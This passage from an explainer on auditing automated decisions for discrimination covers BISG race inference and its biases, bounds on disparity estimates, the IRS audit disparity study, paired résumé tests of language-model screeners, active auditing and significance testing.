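Chasalow and colleagues prove that assigning everyone to their likeliest group always shrinks the measured gap in a given place if the assignment makes some errors and names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race there. The gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two groups' error rates. At the lender, 14.3% of the people labelled A and 27.3% of those labelled B are in the wrong group, so the 19-point gap shrinks by 41.6%, to 11.1 points. An auditor who learned the two error rates from a sample of people of known race could therefore divide 11.1 by 0.584 (1 minus 0.416) to recover the 19 points.

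Using labels also distorts estimates of each group's size. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter to the most likely race, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. An auditor can also use the probabilities to calculate a weighted approval rate for each group, counting Lee as 0.71 of a white applicant, 0.16 of a Black applicant and so on.

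Weighting doesn't help when the errors are related to the outcome. This became a practical dispute after the US credit regulator used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that the case ended in a $98 million settlement. Studies of mortgages, where lenders do record race, had found that BISG tended to overstate racial gaps, and Chen and colleagues tried to explain why.

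In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40. The auditor mislabels 30 disadvantaged people as advantaged, and they are the only people in their group who got loans.

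Errors in the inferred attribute can also hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a neighbourhood is half A and half B, and a lender approves 80% of its A residents and 40% of its B residents. Everyone there has the same inferred probability of being A, so weighting by that probability gives both groups an approval rate of 60%. Weighting is accurate only if people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their race.

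Chen and colleagues then compared both methods with the truth in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race from addresses alone. Assigning labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. The overstatement generally grew when they labelled only people whose probability exceeded a stricter cut-off. At a cut-off of 90%, 63% of applicants had no label and dropped out of the comparison. An auditor could therefore change the result by choosing another cut-off, and so should report results at several cut-offs.

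### Bounds on the true gap

Kallus and colleagues prove that unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision, even unlimited data can't determine the exact gap without further assumptions, and can only rule out some values.

Suppose the same lender approved 930 of the 1,240 applicants in its northern district and 418 of the 760 in its southern one, and the auditor knows from census shares that 1,080 of the northerners and 120 of the southerners are in group A. Only 160 northerners are in group B, so at least 770 of the 930 approved northerners must be in group A, and possibly all of them. In the south, the lender may have approved anywhere from none to all 120 members of group A. Its total approvals in group A therefore lie between 770 and 1,050, which leaves between 298 and 578 for group B.

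| | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible approvals in A | 64% | 72% | −8 points |
| Most possible approvals in A | 88% | 37% | +50 points |

These are the tightest limits the data alone support, and they don't show which group fares worse. Adding surnames would narrow the limits if the surnames predicted group membership well.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, get much narrower bounds by using a small sample of people whose group is known. They estimate the gap in two ways. The weighted estimate gives the lender approval rates of 73% and 59%, a gap of 14 points. The other estimate fits a straight line to the districts' approval rates, which rise from 55% in the south, where group A's share is 16%, to 75% in the north, where it is 87%. Extending that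 line to shares of 0% and 100% gives a gap of 28 points.

The true gap lies between 14 and 28 points if two conditions hold. Among people with the same inferred probability of being in A, the lender must approve members of A more often than members of B. Within each group, it must approve people with a higher inferred probability more often. If both patterns are reversed, the estimates swap roles as lower and upper bounds, and the true gap still lies between them. If only one is reversed, the true gap lies outside the range.

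The auditor uses the sample to check these conditions. Suppose that in the sample the lender approved 76% of group A and 69% of group B in the north, and 67% and 53% in the south. Both conditions hold, and the auditor can report a gap of at least 14 points, apart from sampling error. The same method works for error rates if the auditor applies it only to people with the relevant true outcome. On voter and COMPAS data, the method produced bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

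### Who gets the wrong label

In the latest study of errors, Dasanaike compared the race BIFSG rated most likely with the race voters had reported, in files covering more than 38 million people. The table shows the share of voters BIFSG classified correctly.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

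Marriage explains much of the difference in accuracy between women and men. Most married American women take their husband's surname, so a woman who marries a man of another race often acquires a surname that suggests his race rather than hers. About 13% of the Asian women shared a surname with a partner of another race. Excluding them cut the accuracy gap between Asian women and Asian men from 9.6 to 4.9 points.

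North Carolina's files also record voters' earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who now shared a surname with a man of another race, the method was right for 10.9% when it used the current surname and 50.6% when it used the earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

These errors bias an audit if the affected women also have different outcomes from other Asian women, and Dasanaike derives a formula for the size of the bias. Suppose 13% of a lender's Asian female applicants have such surnames, and their approval rate differs by 10 points from that of the other Asian women. If the method assigns them a 10% chance of being Asian on average, compared with 65% for the others, the weighted approval rate for Asian women would be off by about 1 point. An error of that size could matter if the gap in approval rates being audited were 2 points, but wouldn't matter much if it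 were 19.

The finding also weakens BIRDiE, a more recent alternative to weighting introduced in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023). BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. Women who married someone of another race differed politically from other women of their race, which breaks that assumption. BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian women and men. Using maiden names, or ignoring the surname of women who share it with their partner, removed much of the bias. An auditor who reports results for intersectional groups such as Asian women should therefore ask whether the lender has previous surnames on record.

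### Keeping the answers from the audited party

People may be more willing to state their race if the company making decisions about them never sees the answer. A third party can collect the answers, receive the decisions from the company and return only totals for each group. Everyone must trust the third party, and EU conditions on sharing sensitive data may prevent this arrangement.

Secure multiparty computation reduces the need for trust by splitting each answer between organisations. Suppose three approved applicants answer 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means group B. Software splits each answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. One organisation receives 5, −3 and 8, and the other receives −4, 3 and −7. Neither can tell anything about a person from its own numbers. Each organisation publishes only the sum of its numbers. The two sums, 10 and −8, add up to 2, which is the number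 of approved applicants in group B. Real systems use the same principle with more elaborate arithmetic.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has used both inference and surveys. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the US housing department alleging that its software discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. Elzayn and colleagues describe the resulting Variance Reduction System, which estimates how far the racial make-up of the people who see an advertisement differs from that of the eligible audience. It uses a version of BISG with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so they reveal very little about any one person. Meta also hired the polling company YouGov to ask users about their race outside Meta's platforms, with secure multiparty computation protecting the answers.

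Encryption and added noise don't make the underlying data more accurate. Encryption doesn't correct a wrong guess based on a surname, and noise makes estimates for small groups less precise. An auditor still needs to know the response rate, the errors in the inferred data and how much noise the company added.

### Black taxpayers and US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the IRS nonetheless audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people.

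The weighted method gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line method gave a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

To check that the truth lay between the two estimates, Treasury economists matched taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register. They did this in a separate, secure environment and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. Both conditions held among the 47% of taxpayers who had a unique match, about 2.5 million people. The results also changed little when the researchers inferred race from addresses alone or corrected the probabilities using the North Carolina data. The wider bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not have shown even the direction of the gap.

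The bounds were less reliable for some smaller groups. Among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low to moderate incomes, the researchers could not confirm one of the conditions for the bounds. In the matched data, the true gap for these taxpayers was slightly above the upper bound.

Most of the overall gap arose among people who claimed the credit. The IRS chose most of these audits with an automated program designed to find wrongly claimed credits. The researchers used audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing. If the program had looked for the largest total unpaid tax, it would have selected Black claimants less often than others. As with the hospital algorithm, much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict.

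In a letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) wrote that internal work had confirmed the general findings. He promised far fewer postal audits focused on the credit, reported a change in how the scoring used information about where children live, and announced trials of two other selection methods. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) later reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division responsible for most audits of the credit started 86,521 of them that fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model but had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity. It agreed to monitor its audit selections every year.

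Fewer audits alone would not make selection fairer. If the IRS halves the audit rate for both groups, the gap in percentage points also halves, but the ratio between the rates stays the same, so Black claimants remain as disproportionately likely to be audited as before. Staff cuts make later figures harder to interpret. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024 after losing tens of thousands of employees, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. A fair test of the new model would compare the ratio of the two groups' audit rates before and after the change, separately for people who claim the credit.

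### Labelling people without their consent

People whose race an auditor infers have not agreed to the inference, usually never find out about it and can't correct a mistake. The Lee in the Alabama example may well be Asian, yet the file gives a 12% chance of it. The worst errors are also concentrated in particular groups, such as Asian women who took a husband's surname. Someone may leak a list of inferred ethnicities or use it for another purpose, and better inference methods increase that danger. A government that wanted to persecute a religious sect, for example, would find a program that can infer sect from Lebanese voters' names as useful as an auditor would.

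Refusing to infer the protected attribute also harms whichever group the system treats worse. The IRS neither asked about race nor used it to select taxpayers for audit, yet the researchers found comparable disparities in all the other years they checked between 2010 and 2018. They could not have measured the gap nationally without inferring race. Asking taxpayers would have let them choose whether to disclose their race, but a low response rate might have made the result unreliable.

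The objection is strongest when an organisation uses an inferred label to decide how to treat someone. An audit needs only totals, so the auditor can calculate the probabilities, add them up by group and delete them without putting a label in anyone's file. This limits the harm but doesn't amount to consent. If the auditor asks a sample of people and infers the attribute for the rest, the answers used to check the method at least come from people who agreed to give them.

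An organisation has a weaker case for inferring a protected attribute if it could lawfully ask for it but infers it to save money. After reviewing the disparity in tax audits, a subcommittee of the Treasury's advisers recommended that the IRS improve its data on taxpayers' experience by race, and argued that collecting race data would help the agency measure and address inequities (Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024)).

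## Testing a deployed system from outside

Knowing applicants' race or sex is of little use unless the auditor also has decisions to compare. The organisation may hand over its records, or it may refuse, in which case the auditor has to test the system as an ordinary user would. An auditor who invents the applicants doesn't need to find out their race or sex, because the auditor chooses which group each one appears to belong to.

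### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs | Collect advertisements, search results or published figures | Whether visible results differ between groups, but seldom why |
| Queries | Submit chosen inputs and see the decisions | Whether changing one input changes the decision |
| Scores | Also see how far each input falls from the threshold | Whether an input moves the score even when the decision stays the same |
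| Past decisions | Count real decisions by group | Selection rates and impact ratios for the people who applied |
| Full model and data | Examine the label, training examples and formula, and train alternatives | Where a disparity arose, and whether another model would reduce it |

Head and Metaxa place Sweeney's 2013 study of Google advertisements among the first AI audits. Using only a public search page, Sweeney showed that searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest. But someone who sees only the advertisements can't tell whether the advertiser wrote different text for different names or Google's software had learned which text drew more clicks.

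An auditor with black-box access can run experiments on a system by submitting chosen inputs and seeing the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it provides evidence about the particular system being audited. The equivalent for human decisions would be to gather everyone who hires at a firm, give them a set of applications and watch what they decide.

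*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internal numbers and retrain it, while outside-the-box access provides information about how its developers built and deployed it. An auditor who submitted Black and white versions of the same patient to the hospital algorithm would have received identical scores, and so would have needed more than queries to discover the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

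Deeper access to a classifier doesn't always make an auditor's estimate of the gap between groups more accurate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups, then trained other programs to estimate each gap by querying the classifier. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the estimating program, and whether it received only decisions or also scores and internal calculations. The number of queries and the size of the program affected accuracy more than the depth of access did. The classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data, so the finding may not hold for software that processes free text. Still, if a company won't let an auditor inspect its model, the auditor could reasonably ask to send more queries instead.

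Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, combined different levels of access with a rule for stopping once the evidence was strong enough. They found that access to scores could substantially cut the number of queries needed to compare selection rates, but didn't reliably speed up comparisons of true positive rates. It also helped little when the true gap was close to the permitted limit. Average scores can differ between groups even when the decisions are the same. If everyone in group A scores 0.9, everyone in group B scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7, both groups have a selection rate of 100%.

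A system may behave better under test than in everyday use, so auditors should draw their own samples and compare the results with decisions the organisation has issued.

### How a paired test works

A paired test needs only query access. For a résumé screener, the auditor would take these steps:

1. Build realistic base résumés for the jobs the system handles, including borderline candidates. Résumés that the system would always accept or always reject can't reveal a difference in decisions.
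2. Copy each résumé and change only the signal of group membership, usually the name. Use many names for each group, so that the system's reaction to one unusual name doesn't decide the result.
3. Randomise everything else that could matter, such as which version goes first.
4. Submit the two versions separately under the same settings. Also submit some identical copies, to see how often the system gives different answers to the same résumé.
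5. Compare the two decisions within each pair.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe a mistake of their own that shows why the groups being compared must have equally strong applications. When they reworded their instructions to language models, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But in that part of the test, the Black names were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the other group. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.01.

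Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs of résumés to a screening tool, with these results.

| | Second name accepted | Second name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First name accepted | 180 | 60 |
| First name rejected | 35 | 225 |

The tool accepts 240 résumés with the first name (48%) and 215 with the second (43%), a gap of 5 percentage points. The 405 pairs that received the same decision twice don't help to show which name the tool prefers. If the name made no difference, the other 95 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

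(60 − 35)² ÷ (60 + 35) = 625 ÷ 95 = 6.6

A value this large would arise by chance about once in 100 tests (p ≈ 0.01). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and would give 6.1 here. If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the 240 and 215 as coming from unrelated résumés, p would be about 0.11 and the result would look inconclusive. Pairing removes the variation caused by some résumés being better than others.

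The 5-point gap also understates how often the decision changed. The tool treated the two names differently in 95 of 500 pairs, or 19%. Some of those differences may be random, so the auditor needs the identical copies. In Gao and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave different decisions in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, although the net gap between Black and white names was only 3 points.

### What can spoil the test

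Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race. If a screener rejects an applicant with a distinctively Black name, the cause may be the social class people associate with that name. The applicant loses the job either way, but the auditor can't attribute the whole difference in outcomes between Black and white names to race. Choosing Black and white names with similar class associations reduces the problem, and so does using many names. Keita and colleagues used 670 to 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender.

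The result of an audit may depend on how the test signals a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The models' responses shifted in almost the same way for Black and white users when the kind of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but less consistently for a single group when the kind of signal differed (0.66). Tests using names generally found little or no gap between the groups, while tests using dialect or explicit labels often found one. A name test that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that a system treats applicants equally when their writing reveals their background.

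Unrealistic inputs can hide a difference in treatment. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side and allowed ties, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also gave equal rankings when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran learned more when they gave the candidates different qualifications and balanced these across groups.

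A test that leaves out context can also hide a difference between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models a résumé, a simple instruction to screen it and a warning not to discriminate, and found gaps between groups close to zero. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, one model, Mistral Small 24B, went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates.

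A test that changes only the name can't detect whether a model reacts to proxies elsewhere on the résumé. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, using Howard University and Morehouse College for Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory for white ones. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. An outside auditor could similarly test the invented lender's use of postcodes by submitting applications that differ only in whether the address is in the north or the south of the city.

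When an audit changes several details at once, it can't show how much each one contributed to a gap in the results. Keita and colleagues varied names, titles and pronouns, but also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a second experiment, on 300 résumés, they separated the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. The masculine descriptions raised salary estimates in every case, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in only some. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it made up between about a third and three-fifths of the salary gap. Without the second experiment, readers might have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's apparent sex.

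### Language models as résumé screeners

Jiafu An and three fellow economists generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and names, and had five models score them (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real job advertisements and four pairs of candidates for each. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a test in a Japanese setting.

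| Test | What the model gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VoxDev, GPT-3.5-turbo | Score from 0 to 100 | Women scored 0.45 points above men; Black men scored 0.30 below white men |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Callback, yes or no | Men got callbacks 1.92 percentage points more often |
| Gao and colleagues, 12 later models | Callback, yes or no | Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points; two showed no clear gap |
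| Karvonen and Marks, realistic settings | Interview, yes or no | Gaps of up to 12 points, favouring Black and female candidates |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models | Score | Women scored higher on average; the gap was significant in four models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, five newer models | Rating, yes or no, or ranking | No significant gap after correction |
| Keita and colleagues, five models | Salary estimate | Male versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

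The first two rows show conflicting results for the same model. GPT-3.5-turbo gave women higher scores in one test and fewer callbacks in the other. The two teams used different résumés, asked for different kinds of answer, and may have used different releases of the model. But differences between releases can't explain every such conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two audits of the same dated release of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

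The kind of decision also seems to matter. In most of the recent tests in the table, models favored women when choosing whom to interview or scoring candidates, but Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men in every model they tested. The descriptions used in their test explain part of this difference, and some of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, have long since been replaced by OpenAI. An employer who uses one model both to shortlist candidates and to suggest pay should test each task separately.

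Small differences in score can change decisions near a threshold. An and his co-authors consider an employer that advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants. They calculate that GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would raise Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. These effects would partly cancel in a comparison of all Black applicants with all white applicants, so the auditor needs results for each combination of race and gender.

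Test results for race also conflict. In a 2024 University of Washington study, three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never preferred Black men's names to white men's. Keita and colleagues identify the three as embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that software can compare to find the résumés closest to a job description. Because embedding models don't answer questions, their results may differ from those of a chatbot asked to judge a candidate.

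Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that chat models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suggest that developers' attempts to correct bias after the main training may have caused this. Gao and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the reversal between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly, because none compares the same model before and after the correction. Karvonen and Marks did rule out the simpler explanation that the models were responding to language about diversity in a company's description. When they deleted all of that language, the preference for Black and female candidates remained about as large.

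Vohra and Ravikiran provide the strongest evidence that newer models treat names alike, because they checked whether their method could detect a gap. They added artificial disparities to the medical-triage rankings. Their method measured an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. For hiring, they used extra data to rule out a penalty in the rankings as large as one found in earlier work on charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage.

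In the same study, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest difference between groups, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish which effect was larger. An auditor who always listed white candidates first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

Results from one country may not apply in another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, and another in which researchers changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

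Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't replace a paired test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait. Human review may not correct a model's bias. In a later University of Washington study, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They showed little bias without recommendations but followed the AI's bias when they received them. An audit of the whole hiring process therefore has to test what recruiters do with the model's output.

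### Searching automatically for unequal pairs

In 2017, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced Themis, a tool that automatically tests software for discrimination. The user lists the possible values of each input. Themis then generates random combinations of these values, changes only the protected attribute in each, and checks whether the decision changes. It keeps sampling until it can estimate, within a chosen margin of error, how often this happens.

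Random search is inefficient when discrimination is rare. Suppose a lender's program refuses women but accepts otherwise identical men only when the applicants are self-employed and have incomes in a narrow band. If this affects one combination in 500, a random search of 1,000 combinations will find about two. Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay published in 2018, starts with a random search, then makes small changes to each pair that the program treats unequally, because similar inputs often produce the same fault. (A separate toolkit for computing group measures is also called Aequitas.) Later tools direct the search more precisely. Some analyse the conditions under which a program reaches each decision, while others use a neural network's internal calculations, which requires white-box access.

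The number of pairs found by a directed search doesn't show how many real applicants are affected, because the tool searches where the fault is common. The tool may also generate impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience. A tool that changes only the protected attribute finds nothing in a system like the invented lender's, which has no race input. Engineers can use these tools to find faults before release, but an auditor also needs a sample of real applicants to measure how much harm the faults do.

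*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that starts from decisions about actual people. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, sets them to the values of the better-off group, leaves everything else unchanged and scores the person again. The difference between the two scores is the estimated effect of the protected attributes. If the second score falls on the other side of the threshold, the method flags the decision for review.

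Barach tested this on classifiers he had trained on the COMPAS data and on US census records, where a high income stood for being hired. In one example, a rejected woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough for acceptance. The written explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These account for only 21.5 of the 38.2 points because the explanation comes from a simplified copy of the model.

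In the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55% of the people who were, by this definition, wrongly rejected, compared with 6% for a review that selected people by group. The method also identified changed decisions with an accuracy score of 0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is partly circular, because the same rescoring determines which decisions count as changed, so it doesn't show that the method finds discrimination established in another way.

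The comparison values may not have favoured everyone. Rescoring changed 8.0% of the census decisions, but most of these changes (7.1% of all decisions) were from acceptance to rejection, and only 0.9% were from rejection to acceptance. An auditor using the method should check which group the classifier prefers for each trait. Reversing every flagged decision would have raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, because education and working hours also differed between the sexes. Barach did not test a real applicant-screening product. He recommends sending flagged decisions to a person instead of reversing them automatically.

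### Choosing each query to narrow the estimate

An auditor who must pay for each query, or can send only a limited number, can choose each one based on earlier answers, which is called active auditing. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, were the first to study it mathematically, using the gap in selection rates between two groups. They assume that the auditor knows which kinds of people apply and what family of models the company uses, but not which model in that family.

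Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds an unknown cut-off between £0 and £64,000. The auditor first submits an application with an income of £32,000. If the lender refuses it, the cut-off must be higher, so the auditor tries £48,000 and keeps halving the range. Six queries narrow the cut-off to within £1,000. Because the auditor knows the incomes of both groups, they can then closely estimate the gap in approval rates. Sampling applicants at random would take about 1,330 queries to estimate a gap like the invented lender's to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

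Yan and Zhang's general method works in the same way:

1. List every model in the family that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest gaps that any of these models would produce.
3. If the two are close enough, report the midpoint and stop.
4. Otherwise, choose the query that would leave the fewest further queries in the worst case, and return to the first step.

With many inputs, finding the best query takes too much computation, and Yan and Zhang prove that even a good approximation is hard to find. They propose a faster, randomised method that needs only somewhat more queries. The larger practical problem is that the auditor has to assume a family of models. If the auditor assumes a single income cut-off but the lender also uses postcode, the six queries give a precise but wrong answer.

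Companies may also object that an auditor who can learn this much about their model could copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) addresses this with a method that learns how decisions differ between groups without reconstructing the whole model. It estimates the largest gap between any two groups and reports which kinds of applicant have the largest disparities. The auditor needs to choose queries from a pool of realistic applicants, because a gap among people who never apply has little effect on the overall figure.

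### Why a result expires

An audit covers one version of a system, and its result may not hold for the next. In Gao and colleagues' tests of OpenAI models, the 2023 model favoured white names, a 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant gap.

Re-checking the original test cases may not reveal a later change to the system. Suppose there are 200 equally common kinds of applicant in group A, and an auditor has tested 100 of them at random. If the company's models are flexible enough, the company could switch to a model that makes the same decisions for those 100 but different decisions for the rest. Group A's selection rate could then change by up to 50 percentage points without altering any answer in the audit. Yan and Zhang use an example like this to show that a random sample can measure the current gap between groups accurately and still reveal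 little about a later version of the system.

One proposal is for the auditor to choose queries so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same gap between groups. The result then holds for any update within the same family of models that leaves those answers unchanged. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), Ajarra and Basu object that this requires the auditor to learn almost the whole model, so the company could hardly change anything without invalidating the audit. They propose that the company tell the auditor which family of models it may use next. The auditor then looks for models in that family with the same gap as the current one. The weaker form of the audit finds one such model, and the stronger form finds all of them. Either way, the company has to disclose its plans, and the result doesn't cover changes in who applies.

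An employer can also change a language model's behaviour without installing a new version. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding a company description was enough to create a large gap. Asking some models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor should therefore record the model version, instructions, job description, threshold and date. If the model or its setup changes, the auditor can rerun the original pairs to see which decisions differ, and add new pairs to cover applicants the first test missed.

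## Deciding whether a measured disparity is real

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same approval rate, whether in an organisation's files or in an auditor's test applications. Even a lender that tossed a coin for every applicant would almost always approve a higher share of one group than of the other. The auditor therefore has to judge whether chance could have produced the gap, and then whether the gap is big enough to matter.

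### How sample size limits the answer

The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies by chance. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group and p is the share of all applicants approved, the result is

z = gap ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

For the invented lender, z is 0.19 ÷ √[0.674 × 0.326 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)], or about 8.9. If the lender treated both groups alike, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, the conventional cut-off for statistical significance, and a value as large as 8.9 would almost never occur by chance.

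Now suppose that a small branch approves 30 of 40 applicants from group A and 14 of 25 from group B. The approval rates are again 75% and 56%, but z is only 1.6.

| | 1,200 and 800 applicants | 40 and 25 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 19 points | 19 points |
| z | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 14.8 to 23.2 points | −4.6 to 42.6 points |
| Chance of a significant result if the true gap is 19 points | Over 99.9% | 36% |

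A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The lender's 2,000 applicants are everyone who applied, so the gap among them is known to be 19 points. The interval estimates the gap the same system would produce among other similar applicants, such as next year's.

An audit this small would miss a 19-point gap nearly two times in three, so the lack of statistical significance isn't a good reason for the branch to call its result a pass. The last row of the table gives the chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call the test's power. With the same mix of groups, the auditor would need about 200 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Detecting a gap between 70% and 65% would take almost 2,900.

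Showing that a system is fair also takes a lot of data. A lender that approves both groups at exactly the same rate would need roughly 2,300 applicants for an 80% chance of showing that group B's approval rate is less than 5 percentage points behind. An auditor should do these calculations before collecting data, and state in the report the smallest gap the audit could reliably have found.

An impact ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose an auditor applies the four-fifths threshold to 40 applicants from group A and 25 from group B. If the lender's true approval rates were 75% and 56%, the auditor would clear it about 40% of the time. If the lender's true approval rate were 67.4% for both groups, the auditor would still flag it for disadvantaging group B about 10% of the time. Greenberg's 1979 article *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found both kinds of mistake to be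 common. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the rule a crude test and object to computer scientists treating it as a measure of legal compliance.

### When a real gap is large enough to matter

With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If a lender had a million applicants in each group and approved 75.0% of one and 74.8% of the other, z would be about 3.3. The US employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) therefore refer to practical as well as statistical significance.

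*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) builds practical significance into the test. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and certifies a violation only if the data are strong enough to show that the true gap exceeds it. If the tolerance were 10 points, the auditor could certify a violation by the invented lender, because a one-sided 95% lower bound on its gap is about 15.5 points. At the branch, the bound is slightly below zero, so the auditor could not certify a violation there.

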